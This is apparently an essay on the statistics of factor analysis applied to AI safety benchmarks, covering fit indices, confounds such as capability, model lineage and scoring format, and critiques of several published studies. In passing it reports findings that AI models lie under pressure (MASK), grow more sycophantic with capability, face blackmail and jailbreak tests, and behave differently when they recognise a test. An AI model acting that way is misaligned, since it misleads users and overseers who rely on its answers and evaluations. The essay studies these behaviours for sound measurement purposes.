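Suppose researchers sort 20 safety benchmarks into four groups and put a general safety factor above the four group factors. The model has 166 degrees of freedom, but only 2 test the general factor. The other 164 test whether the benchmarks belong in their groups. The overall fit could therefore be excellent even if the data clearly contradicted the general factor. To test that factor, researchers should compare the model directly with one in which the four group factors correlate freely.

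Cutoffs cause a different problem when researchers use them to decide how many factors to extract. Researchers commonly fit one factor, then two, and so on until the fit is acceptable. Hayduk (2014), in *Shame for disrespecting evidence*, points out that each additional factor improves the fit of an exploratory model, whether or not factors produced the data. With enough factors, the fit will be nearly perfect.

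Montoya and Edwards (2021) tested this procedure with simulated data based on a questionnaire about positive and negative moods. The true model had two factors, but some pairs of items also shared a little extra variation, as items with similar wording often do. RMSEA, CFI and TLI were so sensitive to this variation that using them led to too many factors. SRMR usually led to the right number, although earlier research found that it works less well with categorical data such as passes and failures. Montoya and Edwards advised against using fit indices to choose the number of factors when evaluating a scale.

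Small overlaps of this kind are likely among safety benchmarks, since different benchmarks may borrow prompts from the same source. A researcher who added factors until CFI reached 0.95 might have to name a third factor that reflected only the similarity between two benchmarks' prompts.

### Exact fit or approximate fit

Some methodologists concluded that researchers should stop using fit indices and return to the chi-square test of exact fit. Barrett (2007) recommended "banning ALL such indices" as evidence that a model is acceptable. Peugh and Feldon (2020), in *How Well Does Your Structural Equation Model Fit Your Data?*, quote his suspicion that social scientists look for an index that lets them call the fit acceptable because they cannot face the fact that most of their models do not fit.

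Hayduk makes the most detailed case for exact testing. In many significance tests, the null hypothesis is that there is no effect, and researchers hope to reject it. In a test of a factor model, the null hypothesis is the researcher's own theory and everything it implies about the covariances. If the data differ from those implications by more than chance would explain, that is evidence against the theory, and the researcher should investigate the reason.

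Hayduk mainly argues that the amount of misfit does not show how serious a model's error is. A model with reversed causal arrows can fit perfectly if it is equivalent to the true one, and slight changes to that model will produce only slight misfit. So a small misfit might come from a trivial omission or from a model that is wrong about what causes what. An RMSEA of 0.04 gives researchers no grounds to assume that the error is small.

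Defenders of fit indices often reply that every model would fail the chi-square test in a large enough sample. Hayduk considers this a statistical mistake. For a correct model, the average chi-square equals its degrees of freedom at any sample size. Chi-square keeps rising with sample size only if something is wrong with the model or its assumptions.

People who favor approximate fit accept this but doubt that correct models exist. Browne and Cudeck (*Alternative Ways of Assessing Model Fit*, 1992) and Steiger, who developed RMSEA with Lind, considered exact fit an unrealistic hypothesis. A model simplifies the process that produced the data, so researchers already know it is false and learn little by rejecting it. It is more useful to estimate the size of the error of approximation. Based on practical experience, Browne and Cudeck suggested that an RMSEA of about 0.05 indicates a close fit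 and one of up to about 0.08 a reasonable error.

Beribisky (2023), in *Evaluating the Performance of Existing and Novel Equivalence Tests*, notes that the designers of fit indices meant them as effect sizes, to be interpreted on a continuous scale. Researchers who compare an index with a cutoff are carrying out an informal significance test, without the error rates of a real test. Much of the criticism of cutoffs is therefore compatible with the original case for approximate fit.

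Both sides quote the statistician George Box, who wrote that all models are wrong but some are useful. Hayduk adds that Box told scientists to look for what is importantly wrong and not to worry about "mice when there are tigers abroad". The two sides disagree about whether the size of the misfit helps researchers tell important errors from minor ones.

The example with refusal and truthfulness supports Hayduk on this point, because the same error produced both very large and very small misfits. But the exact test does not distinguish minor errors from serious ones either. With thousands of AI models, it could reject a good factor model because a few benchmarks had skewed scores. With 134 models, it would usually miss the error in the example if the loadings were 0.5. Hayduk's advice to investigate every significant misfit is sound, and researchers can follow it while also reporting the size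 of the misfit. Neither a low RMSEA nor a non-significant chi-square confirms that the model is right.

### Cutoffs for the model at hand

A third group of methodologists accepts Hu and Bentler's method but wants researchers to repeat it for every new model. In *Why we need to abandon fixed cutoffs for goodness-of-fit indices*, Groskurth, Bluemke and Lechner (2023) use a large simulation to argue that fixed cutoffs are valid only for conditions like those in the simulations that produced them. McNeish and Wolf developed the best-known replacement, dynamic fit index cutoffs, published in *Psychological Methods*.

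The researcher enters a fitted model and the sample size. The software treats the estimated loadings and factor correlations as true and simulates many data sets from a population in which the model is correct. It also simulates data from populations in which the model is wrong in a specified way, for example because it omits some cross-loadings. It then fits the researcher's model to all the data sets and compares the two distributions of each fit index. The ideal cutoff would reject at least 95% of the wrong models and no more than 5% of the correct ones.

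According to the software guide *Dynamic Fit Index (DFI) Cutoffs for CFA Models*, the planted errors for models with several factors follow Hu and Bentler's approach, with one level of severity for each factor beyond the first. A three-factor model thus gets two sets of cutoffs, one for a smaller error and one for a larger one. Researchers can then report roughly how severe a misfit is, not just whether the model passes.

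*The simulation-cum-ROC approach* (2025) starts from similar simulations but chooses the cutoff with a technique from signal detection. For each possible cutoff, the researcher compares the share of wrong models it would reject with the share of correct models it would reject. This lets the researcher see when an index cannot separate wrong models from correct ones.

Such cases are probably common with AI benchmarks. In the example with loadings of 0.5, the wrong model had an SRMR of 0.027. But with only 134 AI models, sampling error alone would give a correct one-factor model an SRMR of roughly 0.03, so no SRMR cutoff could reliably tell the two models apart. A simulation tailored to the case would show this, but a researcher using only the conventional cutoff of 0.08 would have seen the wrong model pass easily.

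Dynamic cutoffs clearly improve on fixed ones but have limits. McNeish and Wolf (2024), in *Direct Discrepancy Dynamic Fit Index Cutoffs for Arbitrary Covariance Structure Models*, acknowledge that earlier versions covered only certain models and response scales, and offer one meant for any model of covariances. Researchers still have to decide which errors to simulate. Cutoffs that reliably detect a missing cross-loading may not reveal that a general factor in the model does not exist, and simulations cannot find a cutoff for errors that leave the covariances unchanged.

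### Equivalence testing

The null hypothesis of the chi-square test is that the model fits. A small sample makes this hypothesis harder to reject, which helps a researcher who wants to keep the model. In equivalence testing, the null hypothesis is instead that the misfit is at least as large as some tolerable amount, so the researcher can accept the model only by showing that the misfit is smaller.

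In practice, the researcher calculates a confidence interval for the fit index. For RMSEA, the upper end of the interval must lie below the tolerable value, and for CFI the lower end must lie above it. Suppose a statistical model with 7 degrees of freedom has an RMSEA of 0.05 in a sample of 134 AI models. This meets the usual cutoff of 0.06, but the upper end of the 90% confidence interval is about 0.12, so the data do not rule out a misfit twice as large as the cutoff allows. The researcher would need a larger sample before accepting the statistical model.

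MacCallum and colleagues proposed an equivalence test for RMSEA in 1996, and Yuan, Marcoulides and colleagues extended the approach in 2016 and 2017 with tests for CFI and benchmarks adjusted for df and sample size. Peugh and Feldon introduced equivalence testing to education researchers in 2020, with cautious optimism. They withdrew their support in *The Answer is “No”*, a later comment on their own article. They cited new simulations in which equivalence tests too often rejected good models and accepted bad ones, and did no better than chi-square under common conditions such as samples of up to 300, missing data and skewed scores. They pointed readers to the newer dynamic cutoffs, but warned against adopting them before researchers had tested them more widely.

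The evidence against equivalence testing is mixed. In one set of the simulations Peugh and Feldon cited, it did better than Hu and Bentler's cutoffs, though dynamic cutoffs seemed less affected by irrelevant features of the model. Beribisky found that equivalence tests controlled false acceptances and had considerable power to identify well-fitting models in medium and large samples. In small samples, they were less likely than ordinary cutoffs to support a bad model. *A Note on Comparing Equivalence Testing with Conventional Criteria* (2025) argues that the critics mostly misunderstood the method and applied it incorrectly.

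Part of this dispute comes from different expectations. When the sample is small, a good statistical model will often fail an equivalence test, which looks like a flaw in the test to someone who wants a verdict on every model. This caution seems appropriate for studies of AI benchmarks, where samples of a hundred or so AI models often leave a fit index very uncertain. But the researcher must still choose how much misfit to tolerate, and choosing an RMSEA of 0.06 for every statistical model brings back the problem with noisy benchmarks. With a large sample of AI models, the one-factor model with loadings of 0.45 would pass the equivalence test too, because its true RMSEA is 0.058.

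### What a perfect cutoff would settle

A cutoff free of all these problems would always reject the one-factor model of refusal and truthfulness and always accept the two-factor model, whatever the loadings and the number of AI models. Researchers could then be confident that one factor cannot reproduce the correlations and that two can.

Meeting a cutoff would still show only that the covariance matrix implied by the model is close to the observed one. It would not support the factors' names or rule out equivalent models. The two refusal benchmarks might form their own factor because both measure a disposition to refuse, or because the same judge scored them. To find out which, researchers would have to look at how the benchmarks produced their scores.

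## What else can make AI models' benchmark scores correlate

A factor summarises how the AI models in a sample differ. If all the models scored the same on each benchmark, there would be no correlations and no factors, however safe or unsafe the models were. To interpret a factor, researchers need to know how the models in their sample differ. Models on a public leaderboard can range from under 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) to over 140 billion. They also differ in general ability, who made them, and which older model they derive from. Any of these differences can make scores on many benchmarks correlate.

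### Model size

Kearns studied the effect of model size on correlations between benchmark scores, using 4,395 AI models from the Open LLM Leaderboard. The scores came from 19 subtasks of BBH, which include counting objects, detecting sarcasm and keeping track of objects that people swap. The average rank correlation between subtasks was 0.64. Kearns then predicted each AI model's scores from its parameter count and correlated the differences between the actual and predicted scores, which lowered the average to 0.48.

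Size therefore explains some of the shared variation, but much remains. Parameter count is a crude measure of scale, because developers may train two models of the same size on very different amounts of text. Some of the remaining 0.48 could come from differences in training that parameter count doesn't reflect.

Kearns next compared four exploratory factor models, each with five factors. In two of them, the logarithm of an AI model's size helped to predict its position on the factors. Kearns calls this approach, when combined with transformed scores, the structured capabilities model. The transformation is useful because scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve as models grow, starting near the guessing rate and levelling off near 100%. Apart from a rescaling for each subtask, it replaces a score B with

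B′ = ln[(B − c) / (1 − B)]

where c is the guessing rate. With two answer options, c is 0.5. An increase from 75% to 85% then adds 0.85 to the transformed score, while an increase from 85% to 95% adds 1.35.

| Factor model | Chi-square | CFI | RMSEA | SRMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores, with size | 3,615 | 0.968 | 0.089 | 0.016 |
| Transformed scores, without size | 1,547 | 0.984 | 0.062 | 0.011 |
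| Transformed scores, with size (structured capabilities) | 2,127 | 0.978 | 0.068 | 0.014 |

The fourth model, which used raw scores and left out AI models' size, had an RMSEA of 0.088. One of its five factors accounted for 72% of the explained variance, and 15 of the 19 subtasks loaded more strongly on it than on any other factor. An AI model's size predicted 47% of the variation in its position on this factor. Kearns concludes that the factor is a proxy for scale and that including size in the analysis shows that it is illusory. In the structured capabilities model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the explained variance, so none was dominant.

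But the model with transformed scores and no size had almost the same factors, with shares of 41%, 37% and 14%. The transformation seems to have split the dominant factor, and adding size made little difference. Rotation can also split one large factor into several, so the number of large factors is weak evidence in either direction. Kearns's results show that a dominant factor can overlap heavily with size, but size left more than half of the factor's variation unexplained, so they don't show that the factor is only size.

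The version without size fits better than the structured capabilities model on all four measures in the table. Kearns prefers the structured model because its AIC and BIC are lower. These two criteria fall when a model makes the data more probable and rise with its number of parameters. With transformed scores, including size lowered AIC from 222,038 to 218,743.

These results conflict because the criteria measure different things. The structured model has to reproduce the 19 covariances between the subtasks and size with only five coefficients. This adds 14 conditions that the other model does not have to meet, so chi-square rises by 580. AIC and BIC improve because an AI model's size helps predict its scores. Neither result shows what the factors are.

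Kearns nevertheless calls the factors "construct valid capability estimates", at least as far as BBH allows. Kearns inferred from the loadings that the first factor covers simple counting and parsing, the second covers reasoning and sarcasm, and the third covers problems with many steps.

A prediction test supports the factors better than their fit does. Kearns left out each subtask in turn, estimated the factors from the other 18, and predicted the scores of the best-performing fifth of AI models on the missing subtask. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 3.56 for predictions from model size alone, so the factors contain information that size does not. Principal components, a simpler way of summarising the scores, had an average error of 1.47, but the difference from the factors' error was not statistically significant, and a single subtask accounted for 70% of it.

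### General capability

General capability can raise safety scores because many safety benchmarks require knowledge or reasoning. An AI model that does not understand a question is unlikely to answer it truthfully, even if it is disposed to be honest. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how closely scores on safety benchmarks followed capability in the models of the time. The title refers to the practice of presenting capability gains as progress on safety.

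The researchers first collected 26 chat models' results on 12 capability benchmarks and calculated the first principal component, the weighted sum of scores that varies most across models. They used this component, which captured 71% of the variance, as a capability score. They then correlated it with the models' scores on each safety benchmark, where higher always meant safer. They also correlated the safety scores with training compute, the estimated amount of computation used to train each model. They repeated the analysis with 27 base models, which had not had chat training, and found broadly similar results.

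| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups equally in decisions | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that people wrote to get around refusals | −0.31 | −0.15 |
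| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user prefers | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacking knowledge that could help with biological weapons | −0.88 | −0.91 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average. If ETHICS and TruthfulQA had nothing in common except capability, we would expect them to correlate at about 0.82 × 0.81 = 0.66. A factor analysis could then return a strong factor that someone might call "integrity". The negative correlations are a problem for anyone who wants a single safety factor, because the more capable models in this sample did better on TruthfulQA but were more sycophantic.

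The choice of metric can also make a score depend partly on capability. An AI model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose one model is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time, and another is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated. But the Brier score, a common measure of calibration error, adds a term that here equals 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the first model and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the second. Ren and colleagues found that, across chat models, calibration results based on the Brier score had a 0.96 correlation with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for a metric that leaves out this term.

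Ren and colleagues concluded that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability and compute. But a high correlation does not prove that a benchmark measures only capability. More capable AI models might really be more truthful, or developers with large computing budgets might also do more safety training. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need a test that separates what an AI model knows from what it is willing to say.

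*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures accuracy and honesty separately. A model first answers a neutrally worded factual question, then makes a statement in a situation that pressures it to lie. An answer counts as accurate if it matches the facts, and a statement counts as a lie if it contradicts the model's earlier answer. Across 27 AI models, training compute correlated with accuracy at 0.87 and with honesty at −0.60. A researcher who treated TruthfulQA as a measure of honesty could therefore conclude that larger models are more honest when, at least on this test, they were less honest.

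Later studies have found that the link with capability varies among types of safety benchmark. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 AI models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 for their main analysis. Benchmarks on ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with others in their own category, and for privacy and unsafe behaviour the correlation with capability was negative. The exceptions were benchmarks on refusal and over-refusal (refusing harmless requests), which correlated strongly and negatively with each other, as one would expect if some models are more cautious than others.

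Capability can affect scores on a benchmark meant to measure something else. In one question from BBQ, a social bias test, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the AI model is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that the question can't be answered. Desai and colleagues point out that a model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons poorly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average.

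The sample of AI models can affect a correlation as much as the benchmark does. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) studied safety tests for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Among their first 21 models, a measure of knowledge correlated at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. With 40 models, the correlation was −0.16. The correlation between knowledge and resistance to jailbreaks rose from 0.08 with 21 models to 0.34 with 41. Neither change was statistically clear, but a researcher could have drawn quite different conclusions from the smaller and larger samples.

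Scores on other recent benchmarks show little connection with capability. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures models' tendency towards dangerous behaviour in areas such as cybersecurity, found only a weak correlation with a widely used capability rating. On *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a human rights benchmark, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 lower on avoiding harm. Researchers therefore can't assume that every safety factor simply reflects capability, and have to check for each set of benchmarks and models.

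### Shared lineage

The usual statistics for factor models assume that the cases in a sample are independent, but AI models often are not. Many are fine-tunes, which developers make by training an existing model further. Others are merges, which combine the parameters of several models, or distilled models, which learn from another model's outputs. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) examined 21 models of the same design and found that they belonged to only six family trees, so a study that used them would have 21 rows of data from six origins.

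Related models also tend to behave alike. *LLM DNA* (2025) built a family tree of 305 models from their behaviour alone, and the tree consistently grouped models from the same family. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. On one leaderboard with 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and, on a larger leaderboard, between models with the same basic architecture.

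If a researcher tests 20 AI models and accidentally enters each row of results five times, the correlations and loadings stay the same, because the copies contain no new information. But the software calculates as if there were 100 models, so standard errors shrink to less than half their proper size and chi-square becomes about five times as large. Fine-tunes of the same model have a similar effect, though it is weaker because they are not exact copies.

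If all families are the same size, the effective sample size for a correlation between two benchmarks is roughly

N / [1 + (m − 1)r²]

where N is the number of AI models, m is the number in each family, and r is how strongly members of a family resemble each other on each benchmark. With 134 AI models in families of about seven and a resemblance of 0.8, the effective sample is 134 ÷ 4.84, or about 28. An observed correlation of 0.50 would then be compatible with a true correlation from about 0.16 to 0.74. The earlier interval, which assumed 134 independent models, was 0.36 to 0.62.

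Lineage can also inflate chi-square and make a correct factor model appear to fit badly. In the invented example with eight benchmarks and three factors, a correct factor model would have an average chi-square of 7 if the AI models were independent. With these families, the average would be about 7 × 4.84 = 34, if the families differed from one another in the same pattern as their members did. The observed value of 25, which seemed to be strong evidence against the three factors, would then be unremarkable. A correct factor model would have an RMSEA of about 0.17.

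Including related models in a sample can also produce factors. If one developer trains seven related models to refuse very readily, all seven will score high on every refusal benchmark. A factor that separates them from the other models may then reflect one decision by one company. Calculating wider confidence intervals can't fix this, because the factor does describe the sample.

The Open LLM Leaderboard probably has both problems. According to Kearns, its 4,576 models had only 64 distinct architectures, and researchers who analysed an earlier version cut 3,862 models to 591, partly by removing near-duplicates. When thousands of models are related, very small standard errors don't reliably show whether a factor would appear among models from other developers.

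Researchers can get more realistic intervals by resampling whole model families instead of individual models, as Desai and colleagues did with 31 families. Wang and colleagues resampled developers. After adjusting for knowledge, they found a correlation of 0.72 between resistance to jailbreaks and scores on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks. Treating the 19 models as independent would give an interval of about 0.38 to 0.89, while resampling the eight developers gave 0.17 to 0.97. The correlation is probably positive, but its size is very uncertain.

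Linguists face the same difficulty because related languages inherit features from common ancestors. When *Computational Typology* (2025) included language families in its statistical model, one correlation between individual languages was 0.50, with an interval from −0.67 to 0.98. Comparing AI models in pairs doesn't avoid the problem. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026), 20 variants of one model form 190 pairs, but each variant appears in 19 of them, so the paper omits ordinary standard errors.

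These corrections all require researchers to know which AI models are related, and developers do not always disclose this. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. They knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. Merged models are also hard to classify because they can belong to several families.

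### Scoring format and test recognition

Benchmarks can also correlate because of how they elicit or score responses. Psychologists call this shared variation a method factor. Desai and colleagues compared benchmarks that used multiple choice, exact matching of written answers, or a language model as judge. Two benchmarks with the same format tended to correlate more strongly, and sharing a format predicted the correlation better than testing the same concept did. One multiple-choice refusal benchmark resembled other multiple-choice benchmarks more than refusal benchmarks with written answers. In particular, using the same language model as judge can make unrelated benchmarks correlate.

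Test recognition may have a similar effect. Some AI models can detect signs that a prompt comes from an evaluation, such as an artificial scenario or a familiar question format. If these signs also made the models more cautious, their scores would rise on every safety benchmark with recognisable prompts, and otherwise unrelated benchmarks would correlate. A researcher might name the resulting factor "harmlessness", although it would not predict how the models behave with ordinary users.

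*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports eight experiments on 37 open models from seven families. It found signs that these models, and not just the most advanced commercial ones, recognise when they are being tested. The paper argues that benchmark scores can therefore overstate how safely a model will act in use. It also argues that test recognition has several separate forms. If so, recognition might affect several factors at once, and researchers could not remove its effect by controlling for a single measure. Recognition would change scores only if it also changed behaviour, so researchers need to measure the two separately.

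### Differences between models and structure within one

Even if researchers exclude all these explanations and are confident that a factor reflects how 134 AI models differ in safety, they cannot conclude that any one of those models contains a safety disposition that makes its own scores rise and fall together. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argued in 2003 that a factor model of differences between people doesn't by itself describe what happens within a person. Peter Molenaar argued in 2004 that the structure of differences between people matches the structure of variation within a person only under strict conditions, which psychological data rarely meet.

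For example, people who type fast usually make fewer mistakes than people who type slowly, because they have had more practice. But any one typist makes more mistakes when trying to type faster.

AI models could show the same pattern. Suppose researchers test three models under cautious, neutral and permissive instructions. Each cell of this invented table gives the percentage of harmful requests that the model refuses, then the percentage of factual questions that it answers truthfully.

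| Instructions | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 64 and 56 | 79 and 71 | 94 and 86 |
| Neutral | 60 and 60 | 75 and 75 | 90 and 90 |
| Permissive | 56 and 64 | 71 and 79 | 86 and 94 |

Under any one set of instructions, the correlation between refusal and truthfulness across the three models is exactly 1. Within each model, the correlation across the three sets of instructions is exactly −1, perhaps because cautious instructions also make the model evade factual questions. Pooling all nine results would still give a correlation of 0.87, because the models differ from each other much more than each one changes with its instructions.

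Most benchmark studies test each AI model under a single set of instructions, so they would record only one row of this table. A factor analysis of many such models would find one strong factor, which someone might call "general safety". A developer who then gave model A more cautious instructions to make it more truthful would make it less truthful.

A factor can also distinguish AI models from each other without corresponding to anything that varies within a single model. If the factor is mostly size, for example, a model's position on it does not change between conversations, because a finished model has a fixed parameter count. Refusal and truthfulness might also depend on one mechanism in some models and on two unrelated mechanisms in others, and the factor for the whole sample might not describe any of them accurately.

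Differences between models are enough for some purposes. A company choosing the safest of several models needs a ranking, which doesn't depend on whether refusal and truthfulness have a common source inside each model. A validity claim about differences between models could also be true even if nothing comparable varied within a model. But people often use factor names to describe a single model, as when they say it is honest and will therefore behave honestly in a new situation. To support that claim, researchers would have to study the model itself, for instance by changing its instructions or training and checking whether the behaviours that the factor links change together.

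## How factor studies of AI benchmarks have used fit

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) ran the first factor analysis of language-model benchmarks, in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*. Their factor model fitted badly, but they interpreted its factors anyway. They used scores from HELM, a public collection of language-model tests, covering 27 of its 34 tasks and 29 AI models, 17 of them from OpenAI and Cohere. They chose three factors using a procedure that weighs fit against simplicity. The resulting model had a CFI of 0.70, a TLI of 0.61 and an RMSEA of 0.26. They called these values "somewhat poor" and attributed them to the small sample.

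The small sample probably explains much of the misfit. The three-factor model has 273 degrees of freedom, and its RMSEA implies a chi-square of roughly 790. But when there are almost as many tasks as AI models, the usual formula inflates chi-square even for a correct model. Bartlett's correction, a standard adjustment for small samples, suggests that a correct model would average about 470 here, which corresponds to an RMSEA of 0.16. The correction may be too mild for so few AI models. A sample this small could not have provided much support for the three factors or a fair test of them.

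The AI models' scores on the "reasoning" factor give reason to doubt its name, which, like the names of the other two factors, came from the first author's annotations of the tasks. Two successive versions of one OpenAI model, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, scored 3.11 and 3.58, while no other model scored above 1.04. These two account for nearly four fifths of the variation on the factor. The tasks that load on it include mathematics problems, but also a test of recognising toxic comments, with a loading of 0.83. These tasks may have little in common except that the two davinci models were unusually good at them.

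Burnell and colleagues checked their results with a Bayesian factor analysis, which is less sensitive to small samples. It grouped the tasks in nearly the same way, but it used the same 29 models and 27 tasks, so it could not show whether the factors would appear in other models. Better evidence comes from instruction tuning, which trains models to follow users' requests. Instruction-tuned models tended to be lower on the language modeling factor (a correlation of −0.50), as the factor's name would lead us to expect, because such training moves a model away from plain next-word prediction.

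### Revising the model until it fits

Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, had far more AI models and a theory to test. They used 591 models from Hugging Face, after removing many with similar names and the same parameter count. They sorted 12 tests into four abilities from a theory of human intelligence (reasoning, specialised knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematical knowledge) and put a general ability above all four.

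This second-order model failed because the variance left over after the general factor came out negative for two of the four abilities, so the general factor would have had to explain more than 100% of their variance. Exploratory models with one and two factors fitted poorly, with TLIs of 0.814 and 0.870.

Ilić and Gignac then built a new model based on what they had seen in the data. It has a general factor, one group factor for the knowledge and reading tests, and correlations between the errors of three pairs of tests. They chose two of the pairs because the tests in them correlated at 0.95 and 0.97. They added the third because the software indicated it would improve the fit.

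The revised model had a CFI of 0.984, a TLI of 0.977, an SRMR of 0.025 and an RMSEA of 0.089. The chi-square test clearly rejected exact fit (250 on 44 df), and the RMSEA exceeded the limit of 0.08 that Ilić and Gignac had set. They accepted the model because its SRMR was low and because RMSEA can be oversensitive to correlated errors that a model omits. But they had already added three such correlations, so if their explanation is right, the tests must overlap in further ways that the model omits.

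The CFI is high mainly because it compares the model with a baseline that assumes the tests are uncorrelated, which fits these data very poorly. The tests correlated at 0.73 on average, and the three knowledge scores correlated with one another at 0.98 or more. Judging from the reported values, CFI would have stayed above 0.95 until chi-square reached about 690.

Researchers may reasonably revise a statistical model after seeing the data, but they then need new data to test the revision. Ilić and Gignac's main analysis used 591 AI models, and they found very similar results in samples of 1,599 and 2,415. However, all three samples came from the same pool, and the largest includes all 591 models.

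They were more careful in naming the general factor. They called it "artificial general ability" and left open whether it reflects intelligence or merely achievement, meaning expertise acquired in training that may not carry over to new problems.

Han, Kumon and Yanaka (2026) tested 88 open models on 54 tasks for a Japanese conference paper, *LLMの知能は人間と同様の構造を持つか？* ("Does the intelligence of language models have the same structure as that of humans?"). They compared three confirmatory structures. The first came from the theory that Ilić and Gignac had used. The second came from Bloom's taxonomy, a classification of learning goals that includes remembering, understanding, applying and analysing. The third came from clustering the scores. CFI was 0.46 for each of the first two structures and 0.76 for the third.

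Han and colleagues then tried seven variants that used only some of the tasks or averaged groups of them. Two variants passed on CFI, TLI and another index called GFI. None of the ten models met the RMSEA limit of 0.06, and the lowest value was 0.112. They set RMSEA aside because it can reject correct models in small samples, and provisionally accepted the two variants.

Sample size does not convincingly explain the poor fit of one of them, the Bloom model for AGIEval, a set of questions from human exams. The model assigns nine tasks to three factors. If each task loads on one factor and the factors can correlate, it has 24 degrees of freedom, and its RMSEA of 0.138 implies a chi-square of about 64. With normally distributed scores, a correct model would produce a chi-square that large in fewer than one in a thousand samples.

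In the other accepted variant, Han and colleagues replaced 48 subtasks with two averages, which was sensible because the AI models could not solve many of the subtasks at all. But a good CFI for a few averaged scores does not show that the structure holds for the 54 tasks they set out to explain. They named the variant's factors by looking at the benchmarks in each group, and then noted that the factors resembled the abilities in the human theory.

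### Stability and prediction in place of fit

Other recent studies rely less on fit indices. In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) tested 60 AI models from 24 families on 44 tasks. They extracted eight factors, enough to explain 85% of the variance, and called them skills. They used GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 to propose names for the factors from summaries of the tasks that loaded most heavily on each.

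Maimon and colleagues tested the factors' stability by repeating the analysis with some models or tasks left out. All eight factors reappeared with little change when they removed a random 30% of the AI models, and changed even less when they left out one task at a time. For each of 20 AI models, they also estimated its skills from its scores on 12 tasks and used those estimates to reconstruct its scores on all 44. The reconstruction was accurate for 19 of the 20 models.

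These results are good evidence that the 44 tasks overlap heavily and that researchers could test new models more cheaply. Neither conclusion depends on the factors' names, some of which have little support. The two tasks with the strongest positive loadings on "social and ethical judgment" are a test of recognising toxic comments, at 0.38, and MMLU, a test of general knowledge, at 0.33. No negative loading is stronger than −0.35, so the factor explains at most about 14% of the variance in any task. DeepSeek-R1 graded all 19 tasks that required written answers, so some factors may partly reflect which kinds of answers it tends to score highly.

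Maimon and colleagues checked their skill scores against ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people compare AI models' answers and choose the better one. Across the 13 models in both sources, the average of the eight skill scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the Arena ratings. But a plain average of the task scores had a higher correlation, 0.86, and a single question-answering task reached 0.97. The comparison also used the average of all eight skills, so it is not evidence that any particular skill was named correctly.

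They did compare individual skills with the ratings, but the comparison could hardly have given evidence that a skill was misnamed. When "general NLU" (language understanding) correlated strongly with the ratings, they concluded that people reward broad comprehension. When "precision and fidelity" correlated weakly, they concluded that people overlook precision. Both explanations may be true, but each assumes that the skill was named correctly.

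*BenchMIRT* (2026), by the nonprofit research institute Ai2, also derives its dimensions from the data, without using information about what each benchmark is meant to test. It applies item response theory with several latent variables to 100 open models' answers to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, six on reasoning and ten on safety. The analysis found two main dimensions, which Ai2 named "general reasoning" and "safety", and the same two appeared each time Ai2 repeated it from scratch.

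The safety dimension is narrower than its name implies. Six of the ten safety benchmarks test responses to harmful requests or jailbreaks, and their scores correlate with the dimension at between −0.84 and −0.91. The shared minus sign doesn't matter, because the direction of a latent dimension is arbitrary. But BBQ, which tests social bias, correlates with it at only −0.06, and WMDP, which rewards a lack of dangerous knowledge, at 0.21. "Refusal of harmful requests" would describe the dimension at least as well as "safety". Ai2 acknowledges that a different mix of benchmarks could produce different dimensions.

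Ai2 also hid some answers and used BenchMIRT to predict them. It was right 79% of the time, compared with 70% for a method that assumed each AI model would do as well on a question as on the benchmark as a whole, so the questions differ in ways that the two dimensions partly capture. But the ordinary average was slightly better for ranking AI models by their results on hidden questions.

Some of BenchMIRT's findings are more convincing because other researchers reached similar ones with different data. BBQ correlates with BenchMIRT's reasoning dimension at 0.85. In Burnell and colleagues' much older sample, BBQ loaded on the reasoning factor at 1.01, and Desai and colleagues also found that BBQ tracked reasoning more closely than other bias tests did. BenchMIRT's safety dimension is also much less related to HarmBench's copyright questions than to the rest of HarmBench, which is consistent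 with Stewart and colleagues' argument that the copyright questions depend on memorisation.

In their audit of HarmBench, Stewart and colleagues compared the real results with randomly generated tables of passes and failures that had the same number of AI models and items, and the same pass rate for each item. The real correlations contained more structure than one factor plus chance could explain. They then compared statistical models with different numbers of dimensions by how well they predicted hidden responses, using five random splits of the data. They rejected a single factor but did not conclude that the additional dimensions were real attributes.

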